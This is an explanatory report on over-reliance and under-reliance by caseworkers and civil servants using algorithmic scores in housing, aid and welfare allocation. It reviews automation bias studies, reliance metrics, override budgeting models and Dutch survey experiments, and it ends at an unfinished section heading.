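# How People Use AI Advice When Allocating Humanitarian Aid and Public Services: Over-Reliance and Under-Reliance

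## What AI advice does in aid and public-service allocation

Aid agencies and public offices usually have less to give than people need, and many now use software to help staff choose who gets help. The software gives a score, ranking, forecast or recommendation, and a staff member makes the decision. In this report, "AI decision support" (or "the tool") means any such software, whether it uses machine learning or a simple statistical formula, because staff face much the same problem with either of deciding how much weight to give advice that is sometimes wrong.

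Suppose a caseworker in a city housing office has twelve supported flats and forty applicants. Her screen shows a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, an estimate of their risk of being homeless within a year, and the office expects her to house the twelve with the highest scores unless she has a reason not to. One man has a 3, but he told her by phone that morning that his landlord had given him notice, which no database yet records. This is private information, a relevant fact that the official knows and the tool does not have. If she passes him over because of the 3 and he loses his home, she has over-relied on the tool, because she followed wrong advice when her own judgment would have been better. A woman with a 9 came to her interview calm and well dressed, so the caseworker decides that she will manage and gives the flat to someone else. If the 9 was right, this is under-reliance,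 the rejection of right advice in favour of a worse judgment.

Passing over the woman was an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Housing the man would also have been an override, and a good one, so the number of overrides alone is a poor measure of how well people decide. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

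*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a looser definition that counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. The two definitions differ when the caseworker would have made the same mistake unaided, because the advice then failed to prevent her mistake but did not cause it. The paper also distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A caseworker who distrusts a system may still have to rely on it if her manager wants a written reason for every departure from the list.

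The literature names several tendencies in how people use automated advice, though a single bad decision is not enough to show any of them. Automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting algorithmic advice even when it is at least as accurate as the alternative. Selective adherence is following advice more often when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. For example, a caseworker might readily accept low scores for young men but question them for mothers. The hope behind most of these systems is complementarity, in which person and tool together do better than either would alone.

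### Where the tools enter

The main points of entry run from humanitarian work to the ordinary business of government.

- An aid agency with cash for a fraction of a district estimates each household's poverty from things an enumerator can see or ask about, such as the roof, the livestock and the number of children. Staff or local committees then check the list.
- Resettlement staff decide which town will receive a refugee family, and software can recommend one.
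- Humanitarian funds can release money ahead of a flood or drought on the strength of a forecast. The agencies agree a threshold in advance, the funding trigger, so most of the human judgment comes before the forecast does.
- Child-protection hotlines receive more reports than investigators can visit. A risk score drawn from administrative records appears beside the caller's allegation, and a screener decides whether to send someone.
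- Employment services profile jobseekers: a model estimates each person's chance of long unemployment, and a counsellor decides who gets training or closer support.
- Tax and benefit offices rank files for audit. The scarce thing here is inspectors' time, and selection brings a burden instead of help.

### Four forms of advice

These tools leave officials very different amounts of choice. In the housing office, the caseworker could receive the same model's output in any of four forms.

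| Form | What the caseworker sees | What she still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | A number beside each name | What counts as high, what else matters, and who gets a flat |
| Ranking | Forty names in order | Where to stop and whom to skip |
| Explicit recommendation | "Offer" or "do not offer" beside each name | Whether to accept or override |
| Automatic decision | A notice that the offers have gone out | Nothing beforehand; at most she can reverse an offer later |

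Real systems can move between rows of the table. A score becomes a recommendation once the office colours everything above 8 red, and a ranking of forty applicants for twelve flats is in effect a recommendation to house the first twelve. A recommendation is close to an automatic decision if it takes effect unless someone objects by Friday, or if a reviewer has ten seconds to approve it. The office's rules matter as much as the software. If an override needs a supervisor's signature and agreement needs one click, the caseworker has less choice than the table suggests.

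The form of AI advice probably affects behaviour as well. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the claim that automation bias tends to be greater when a system names a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. The bias also tends to be greater when users get no indication of confidence for each case. The review covers research on human operators and machines, not welfare offices, so it is reasonable to expect the same pattern in allocation, but the review does not establish it.

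### What sets allocation apart

Most early findings about automated advice come from work such as flying, where a warning is either right or wrong and people soon find out which. Allocation has four features that change the consequences of a mistake or whether anyone notices it.

Help that goes to one person is not available to another. When a caseworker wrongly moves an applicant up the housing list, a household that needed the flat less gets it and another gets nothing. A doctor in doubt can often order one more test, but a caseworker cannot house every applicant to be safe.

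Unlike a pilot, who is aboard the aircraft, a caseworker in a housing office does not live with the result of her decision. A wrong decision harms an applicant who did not choose the tool and may not know it exists. The caseworker risks blame, but this does not necessarily depend on how much the applicant is harmed, because she may find it easier to defend a bad decision that matched the tool's score than one that did not.

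The right answer can also be unclear, because "most in need" could mean the poorest applicant today, the one most likely to lose a home, or the one a flat would help most, and these may be three different people. The tool's designers had to pick a target. A caseworker who departs from the score may be misjudging who meets that target, or pursuing another one that the office also cares about. Even when everyone agrees on the aim, nobody may observe the outcome they need to judge the decision. If the office houses the woman with the 9, nobody will learn whether she would have become homeless without the flat. Similarly, hotline staff who don't send an investigator seldom learn what one would have seen. This is called the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is visible only for people who received a particular decision.

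Finally, staff do this work quickly. Parasuraman and Manzey's review includes workload and time limits among the factors that affect automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, which seems right for public offices. A caseworker who has four minutes per file and follows the score may be using her time as well as she can. If the score is wrong, she has still over-relied on it, since the term describes what she did and not why, and the applicant is still harmed. But it is up to whoever set the caseload to fix the problem.

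### Where the two worries came from

Concerns about over-reliance and under-reliance both predate current AI, and neither began in aid or welfare. The concern about over-reliance owes much to flight-simulator studies. Around 1990, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones in simulated flights by twelve airline crews. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other marked items complete automatically (Degani and Palmer, 1991, *Electronic checklists*). Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, then reported on a simulated emergency involving an engine shutdown. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty advice and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

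Retellings have simplified the story. Jovchevski and colleagues say the pilots shut down an engine that was not on fire, but Mosier describes a more complicated scenario in a later book chapter. Birds have been sighted near the runway. After take-off, the fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly, a fire message appears, and the electronic checklist for a left-engine fire opens automatically. The left engine's readings worsen briefly and then recover. The right engine is deteriorating fast, but the electronic aids show nothing about it. A crew that follows the checklist shuts down the better engine and has to land on the worse one. The advice was based on a real warning but left out the more important fact, and a bad risk score is likely to do the same.

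The percentages may rest on very few people. If the emergency involved the same twelve crews, which is not certain, and a third of them used each checklist, then 75% is three crews out of four and 25% is one. The explanation that Mosier and colleagues offered has lasted, and it deserves more weight than the percentages. They proposed that more automatic procedures discourage crews from gathering information themselves.

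Larger experiments with students also found evidence of automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events. The aid missed 6 events in 100 and gave a wrong instruction on 6 more. The students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. A tool can therefore be worth having even if it causes automation bias, but an office that looks only at the average will miss the new errors.

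The same students over-relied on the aid even though they underrated it, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second crew member, telling people to verify every prompt, or showing the word "Verify" on the screen did not reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed. Telling them about the errors that people typically make with such aids reduced that number from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but had no effect on overlooked events.

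Experiments of this kind don't show why people go wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of automation bias, in which users never look at the evidence against the advice, from a strong form, in which they see it and defer to the advice anyway. For example, a caseworker might leave the notes of a phone call unopened, or read them but decide that the score must be right. More time might get the notes read, but it would do less to reduce deference. Both forms require that contrary evidence was available, so a caseworker who follows a wrong score is not biased if nothing in the file contradicts it.

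Under-reliance entered the vocabulary in 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people deal with automation. They used "misuse" for over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" for the neglect of automation, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often forget to account for how rare the event is that an alarm should detect. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a tool flags 90 of them along with 5% of the honest claims. That makes 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 85% of the flags fall on honest people. An inspector who works through a few dozen flags will start to ignore them, including some of the correct ones. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people who work with it. They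 argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes the office that installed a tool partly responsible for a caseworker's errors.

The term "algorithm aversion" came later, from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for the next ten students. The model was more accurate in every study, with human error 15 to 29% larger in the student task and 90 to 97% larger in a task about airline traffic. But people who had seen the model perform, including its errors, chose it less often than people who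 had not. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. Even they tended to choose it less often than people who had not seen its record, although this difference was not statistically significant in one study. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing the human forecaster's larger mistakes mostly did not lower their confidence in the human.

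Officials are in a different position from these participants. The model used the same data that participants saw, so they had no private information, and the experiment was designed so that choosing their own forecasts was a mistake. The housing caseworker who knows about the landlord's notice may be right to prefer her own view, so rejecting a score does not by itself prove aversion. Participants also made one choice for all ten forecasts, whereas a caseworker can accept one score and refuse the next. They learned the true result after every practice forecast, which a caseworker rarely does because of selective labels. She is more likely to lose confidence in a tool because of one absurd score, or a colleague's story about one, than because of its record. One result is more relevant to officials, which is that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than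 against their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom the algorithm threatens to replace, though they are cautious about comparing separate studies.

Research since then has rarely tested people who do the job being studied. Raees and Papangelis found 22 papers published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice with objective metrics, and 20 of them used novices.

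## Measuring whether people rely on advice too much or too little

Researchers usually measure reliance with the judge-advisor design. A participant looks at a case and records a first judgment, the tool gives its advice, and the participant then makes a final decision. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected decisions in steps like these. Researchers need the first judgment to see where the participant and the tool disagreed. Only these disagreements count as evidence of reliance, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. If an officer already thinks that an applicant qualifies and the tool agrees, her approval doesn't show whether the advice influenced her.

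Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for the disagreements.

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person's first judgment was wrong and the tool was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person's first judgment was right and the tool was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

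A perfect score is 100% on both measures. Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance in the strict sense, where the person had the right answer and gave it up. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) also define over-reliance by comparison with what the person would have done alone, and they note that many existing measures don't make this comparison.

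Suppose two officers each disagree with a tool on a similar set of 100 yes-or-no eligibility cases. In each set, the tool is right in 60 cases and the officer in 40. Officer A switches to the tool's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where the tool is right and 20 of the 40 where it is wrong. Officer B also switches 65 times, but in 35 of the 60 and 30 of the 40.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
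| Switches when the tool is right (of 60) | 45 | 35 |
| Switches when the tool is wrong (of 40) | 20 | 30 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 58% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 25% |
| Acceptance rate | 65% | 65% |
| Right final decisions | 65 | 45 |

Following the tool every time would give 60 right decisions, and ignoring it would give 40. Officer A therefore does better than either she or the tool would alone, while Officer B would do better to accept every recommendation without reading it. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell the two officers apart. An officer who accepts 65 of these 100 recommendations could get from 25 to 95 decisions right, depending on which ones she accepts. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if a tool is right two-thirds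 of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. Whether such a change improves decisions depends on how often the tool is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose a new screen raised Officer A's relative AI reliance by ten percentage points and lowered her relative self-reliance by ten. If the tool was right in 60 of the 100 disagreements, she would gain six right decisions and lose four. If it was right in only 40, she would gain four and lose six. A study that reports only one of the measures can therefore make a harmful change look like an improvement.

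### Why trust questionnaires fall short

Asking people how much they trust a tool is easier, and 20 of the 22 papers in the review also included such subjective measures. Raees and Papangelis argue that these cannot replace measures of behaviour, because appropriate reliance depends on telling good advice from bad in each case. A caseworker may also trust a tool highly because it tends to agree with her, so her trust is a poor guide to what she does when it disagrees. Officers A and B could both sincerely rate the tool seven out of ten, even though one of them makes 20 more right decisions than the other.

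*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants with higher scores on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the scores explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so (a correlation of 0.425). This measure counted following advice whether or not the advice was right. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system, so a low score may come from someone who checks the evidence.

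### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance score each decision by how it turned out. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the same standard, that people should follow recommendations if and only if the recommendations are correct. Nobody can meet that standard when the case file doesn't show which answer is correct. If a tool is right nine times in ten on a kind of case, and the officer has no particular reason to doubt it, she should follow it. She will then be wrong one time in ten, and this will count as over-reliance if her first guess was right.

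Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition also leads to contradictions. For example, Officer B gets 45 cases right and would get 60 right by always following the tool, so she seems to rely on it too little. But 30 of her 55 errors come from accepting wrong advice and only 25 from rejecting right advice, so she also seems to rely on it too much.

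Their solution is to compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information. She sees the case file, the person's first judgment and the tool's advice, and she knows how often each of the two tends to be right on cases of that sort. She then picks whichever is likelier to be right or, where errors differ in cost, whichever has the better expected payoff. Guo and colleagues calculate three scores for her:

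- The baseline is what she would get if she had to follow the same adviser every time, either the person or the tool.
- The benchmark is what she would get if she could choose case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best she could do if she had to accept the tool's advice exactly as often as the real person did.

The reliance loss is the score lost by accepting advice too often or too rarely, measured as the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark. The discrimination loss is the score lost by accepting advice in the wrong cases, measured as the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real person's score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining person and tool could add.

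For the two officers, suppose that half of the 100 files have up-to-date income records and half have old ones. The tool is right in 45 of the 50 up-to-date files but only 15 of the 50 old ones. The baseline is 60. The rational decision-maker follows the tool on the up-to-date files and the officer on the old ones, which gives 45 plus 35, so the benchmark is 80. If the rational decision-maker had to accept 65 recommendations, 15 would have to come from the old files, and the expected score would fall to 74. Both officers therefore lose 6 correct decisions because they accept too many recommendations. Officer A loses another 9 because she accepts the wrong ones, and Officer B loses another 29. As shares of the possible gain of 20, the reliance loss is 30% for both, while the discrimination loss is 45% for Officer A and 145% for Officer B. Telling Officer B to be more sceptical would do little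 for her, because she needs to notice the date on the income records.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They did better than they or the AI would have done alone. Adding explanations to the advice brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that over-reliance was the reason. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people accepted advice too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

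In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgment, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people and tools complement each other. Still, people who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words, with about the same reliance loss. The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, is the closest to public administration because it asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. People did better when they gave a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer.

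These results come from online participants, not officials, and the benchmark is an estimate. When case files are detailed, almost every case is unique, so nobody can directly observe how often the tool is right on cases just like it. Calculating the benchmark from the raw data sets it too high, because the rational decision-maker in effect knows the answers, while grouping similar cases sets it too low. Guo and colleagues say that their conclusions held under both methods. Separating the two losses seems the most useful idea here for public offices, because a general instruction to trust the tool more or less can reduce only the reliance loss.

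### What breaks these measures in real offices

All of these measures need an independent first judgment and a known right answer. Offices that show staff the score and the case together never learn what staff would have decided without the score. An override shows that the official disagreed with the score in the end, but an acceptance could mean that she agreed with it, gave up her own view or didn't check.

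Hunter and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the "reliance drill", in which an organisation secretly plants mistakes in a tool's advice and checks whether staff notice them. They offer no data on whether it works. A drill can detect over-reliance but not under-reliance, and they acknowledge that it might lead staff to reject good advice. In a benefits office, a planted error could also cost a real applicant money if nobody caught it in time. For settings like that, they suggest running the drill in a separate training environment, although staff behave less realistically there.

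The known right answer is harder to obtain because of selective labels. Jakubik and colleagues had this problem even in an online experiment. They used real loan records, which show only the result of the lender's own decision, so they had to grade their 121 participants against estimates of what would have happened otherwise. In public services, the outcome is often missing for only one of the possible decisions. A hotline can check a screener's override if she sends an investigator against the tool's advice, but not if she sends nobody. Similarly, an aid agency that follows up only the households on its cash list doesn't learn how much need there was among those it left out. Researchers can estimate some of the missing information, as a study of bail judges did for the value of the judges' overrides, but an ordinary override log does not contain it.

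Private information causes a different problem. A researcher who calculates the benchmark from the case file does not know about the landlord's phone call. The officer's first judgment will partly reflect the call, but it is only a yes or a no, so the researcher cannot tell whether it rests on a fact or a hunch. The imaginary decision-maker may therefore follow the tool in a case where the officer had good reason to reject it.

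An office sometimes has two standards for a right decision. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes a common conflict in frontline services. Policy requires caseworkers to give priority to the most vulnerable household, but managers judge them by results, such as how many households stay housed, which favours whoever would benefit most. An override that helps a less vulnerable household with better prospects is a mistake under the policy but a success by the managers' measure. Officer A's 75% and 50% would change if the same decisions were marked by the other standard. No formula can settle which standard to use, so a study of reliance in a public office should say whose definition of a right decision it adopts.

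Finally, people's own judgments may change as they use a tool. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used an AI to help sort fictitious patients into cases of cold, influenza and dengue. One version of the AI was trained on too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that repeated use could alter the judgments people made before seeing the advice, and they added an analysis of this after registering their plan. The sample is small and the finding exploratory, but it threatens the judge-advisor design because an officer who has absorbed a tool's mistake will make it in her first judgment. She and the tool then agree, so neither measure counts the case.

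Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance took such changes into account. They separate four effects that trials tend to mix. Suppose that, six months into a trial, caseworkers who have never had the tool get 70 of 100 decisions right. Those who receive it for the first time that day get 78 right. Those who have had it from the start get 73 right with it, and 66 if they lose it for the day.

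| Effect | Comparison | Size in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | First use against never | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 73 − 78 = −5 |
| Global | Long use against never | 73 − 70 = +3 |
| Skilling | Tool removed after long use against never | 66 − 70 = −4 |

An office deciding whether to adopt the tool wants to know the global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short pilot would mostly measure the immediate effect and so overstate the benefit. A trial that shows the score on a random half of each caseworker's files has another weakness, because using the tool may also have changed how the caseworker handles the files without a score. In this example, such a trial would probably show a benefit of 7 or 8 instead of 3. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design is biased if automation bias grows over time, if people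 tire of alerts, or if they gradually learn when to trust the tool.

They recommend assigning whole caseworkers to different schedules, with some always having the tool, some never having it, and others starting or stopping on staggered dates. This lets researchers estimate all four effects, although a simple split between caseworkers with and without the tool can estimate the global effect with fewer people. How much this matters in public offices is still unclear. More than half of the trials they reviewed were medical. They also mention an earlier trial with a judge in which researchers looked for carry-over between decisions and found none, but that test may have been too weak to detect it.

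### When one household's place is another's loss

Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person. This is reasonable for diagnosing patients but not for allocating flats, because an override that is right about one applicant may still displace a needier household. Judging an override therefore requires considering both households, but relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure each case separately.

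Pokharel and colleagues build this into a mathematical model. In each period, two households compete for one place. Each has a current level of welfare and would gain a certain amount from the place. The default gives the place to the household with the lower welfare. The caseworker can override the default and give the place to the other household if that one would gain more. For example, household A has a welfare of 20 and would gain 10, while household B has 50 and would gain 30. The default brings total welfare to 80 and the override brings it to 100, but household A stays at 20. Every override takes a place from the needier household. The model subtracts what that household would have gained, but gives the loss no extra weight for its greater need. Someone who thinks the neediest should come first will reject the model's definition of a good override.

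The caseworker also has a limited number of overrides, because free places, managers' patience and staff time are limited. She should use one only when the gain exceeds the value of saving it. Suppose she has one override for two weeks. In half of all weeks the default is already the better choice, and in the rest an override would add ten months of stable housing on average. Saving the override for the second week is then worth five months on average, so she should use it in the first week only if it would add more than five months.

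According to the main theorem, for a broad class of distributions, the size of the gains does not affect how often an ideal caseworker overrides. If every gain doubled, the value of waiting would double too, and she would make the same choices. Her choices depend instead on the shape of the distribution. She should wait if most exceptions help a little and a few prevent a disaster, but she has less reason to wait if most help by similar amounts. In one simulation with two periods, making very large gains more common while keeping the average the same reduced overrides in the first period by 16%. A caseworker who follows a recommendation she thinks is wrong may therefore be saving her exception for a worse case. This would look like over-reliance to someone measuring that case alone, even though it may be the best use of her discretion over the year.

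The evidence comes from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring tool, so Pokharel and colleagues inferred a default from the caseworkers' own decisions. They used a small decision tree with 34 facts about each household as inputs, and counted every placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

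These overrides varied with the supply of places. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers sent the household to shelter instead fell by about 5% for each extra household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, and rose by about 3% for each extra exit from a shelter. When the tree predicted shelter, caseworkers were less likely to choose transitional housing instead after shelter exits and slightly more likely to do so after transitional housing exits, though this last result was only marginally significant. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins.

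This is weak support for the model, and Pokharel and colleagues present it cautiously. They say that the link with free places would also appear if discretion simply responds to scarcity, and that the Monday peak could come from cases that waited over the weekend. They did not observe how many overrides a caseworker thought she could make, or whether the overrides helped anyone. A more basic limit for the study of AI advice is that nobody in St. Louis was rejecting advice. An "override" here is a departure from a statistical summary of colleagues' habits, and some departures may reflect facts that the tree left out. Still, the records give good reason to check vacancies before interpreting a change in override rates as a change in how staff regard a tool.

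Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, study the ranking rule itself, leaving out officials' discretion. They compare strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, with a weighted rule that gives each category a fixed share of the places. Under strict ranking, the relative gap between two social groups can become very large when places are scarce, even if the absolute gap hardly changes. For example, if 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. If those rates rise to 41% and 2%, the absolute gap is still 39 percentage points, but the ratio falls to about 20. Under the weighted rule, the ratio stays almost constant until some category has all the places it needs.

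Moon and Guha illustrate this with shelter figures from a large North American city in October 2024. Families rank above single adults, and refugee claimants make up a larger share of the families. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else, so refugee claimants would be 26% more likely to get a place. If 70% of places went to families and 30% to single adults, weights that Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily, refugee claimants would be 13% more likely to get one. The 26% is far from the extreme ratios that their formulas allow, which occur only when a group is almost absent from the top category. In the model, everyone within a category has an equal chance, so the results show the effect of the rule without any bias from staff.

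A difference in placement rates between groups does not by itself show selective adherence. In the city's example, officials who followed the strict ranking perfectly would still house refugee claimants at a rate 26% higher than other people. To tell whether biased overrides contributed to such a gap, an auditor would need to work out what placements the list would have produced if officials had always followed it, and then check whether their exceptions widened or narrowed the gap.

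## Survey experiments with civil servants and the public

Office records rarely show why officials' exceptions widen a gap between two groups, because the groups' files also differ in other ways. In a survey experiment, researchers write the files and randomly vary one detail, such as the applicant's name or the source of the advice. But participants decide about invented people, and their decisions affect no one. Most of these experiments recruit members of the public, though one large set from the Netherlands also included civil servants. None of the experiments gave allocation advice to aid workers, so any lesson for humanitarian work is inferred from other settings.

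### Which teacher should go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments with the same basic task. Each participant played a board member of a Dutch high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, and had to choose whose contract not to renew. Members of the public are plausible in this role because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents.

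For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The assessment was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the negative assessment never had the 4, so participants had to choose between the lowest score and the worst assessment. About half of the participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted participants as following the advice if they let go of the teacher with the 4.

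Comparing the algorithm with human experts was a deliberate change from earlier experiments on risk scores in American criminal courts, which had compared people who received a score with people who received no advice. Any effect in those experiments could have come from seeing an expert-looking number, whether a person or an algorithm produced it.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
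| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the score when it came from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to follow the algorithm more often than the consultants, but the citizens followed both about equally, at rates of 11.1% for the algorithm and 10.5% for the consultants in the first two studies combined. The combined sample had a good chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants. In every group, roughly eight or nine people in ten let go of the teacher with the worst written assessment.

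### Why equal deference can still be over-reliance

These results are often useful evidence against the fear that officials will obey a computer because it is a computer, but they do not show that officials rely on tools correctly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by asking whether people give an algorithm more weight than a human adviser, which does not measure over-reliance. Suppose 100 caseworkers receive a wrong score from an algorithm, another 100 receive the same score from a consultant, and 30 in each group follow it against their better judgment. The difference between the groups is zero, even though the algorithm misled 30 people.

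The teacher task cannot show whether 11% is too high or too low, because the teachers were invented and nobody knows which would have performed worst. If the personnel officer's assessment was the better guide, the people who followed the score relied on it too much. But a participant who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a fair reason to follow the score, and on that view most participants relied on it too little. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also cannot be calculated, because participants gave no judgment before they saw the scores.

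The comparison gives an office that replaces a consultant's ratings with a model's some reason to think that the new label will not make staff more deferential. It does not show how introducing scores for the first time would change decisions. That would require knowing what staff would have decided without scores, and none of the three studies included a group without them.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are cautious about dismissing automation bias because the classic findings come from fields such as aviation, where people use reliable automation every day. In the first two studies, only 21% of the participants who received algorithmic advice said they knew that public bodies used algorithms. Deference may grow as officials get used to a tool that is usually right, and a one-time survey cannot measure that.

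### The teacher's name

The second study also tested selective adherence. For about half of the participants, the teacher with the 4 had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. For the others, she had a typical Dutch surname. The analysis was limited to the 792 participants of Dutch descent, who followed the score in 12.3% of cases when it counted against the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch surname and in 8.6% when it counted against the teacher with the Dutch surname.

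That is about 47 people out of 383 compared with 35 out of 409. The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which considers only an effect in the predicted direction, but not in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). The one-sided test is legitimate because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered the direction in advance. But it does not allow for an effect in the opposite direction, which their next study found. When they dropped participants who had misread the task, the figures in the second study were 9.5% and 7%, and the difference was not significant.

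The third study repeated the test with 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent. They followed the score less often when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than when it counted against the Dutch teacher (8.3%; two-sided p = 0.020). This pattern changes when the results are split by the source of the advice.

| Participants and source of the score | Followed it against the Dutch teacher | Followed it against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher | Difference in percentage points |
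| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% | −3.6 |

Almost all of the selective adherence among citizens was to human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the bias occurs with both kinds of advice, because the difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. The data are too limited to support that conclusion. With the algorithm, the gap was 22 people out of 189 compared with 23 out of 216, which could easily be chance. They had also predicted that an algorithm would make the bias worse, because its apparent neutrality would make people feel free to act on their prejudices, but the experiment did not support this.

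Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal among civil servants to the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag families for checks. The government resigned over it in January 2021, a few weeks before the survey. About a third of the civil servants named the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. The researchers believe the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and to the faults of algorithms, but cannot say how long this lasted.

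The evidence that the scandal affected civil servants' responses is stronger for algorithms than for discrimination. The 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm and the consultants at similar rates, 6.9% and 8.8%, as one would expect if the scandal had caused the distrust. However, people who missed such a large story may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The study has no similar check for the teacher's name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that civil servants may simply have given the answers that looked best, particularly since the survey reached them through a panel linked to the government. Without civil servants' answers from before the scandal, the study cannot separate a real change in behaviour from more careful answers.

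Some other evidence suggests selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed a risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Selective adherence is therefore a plausible risk in public offices, but these experiments did not show it among officials. The only experiment in this section with serving civil servants found the reverse, though it took place at an unusual time.

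### Whether training improves calibration

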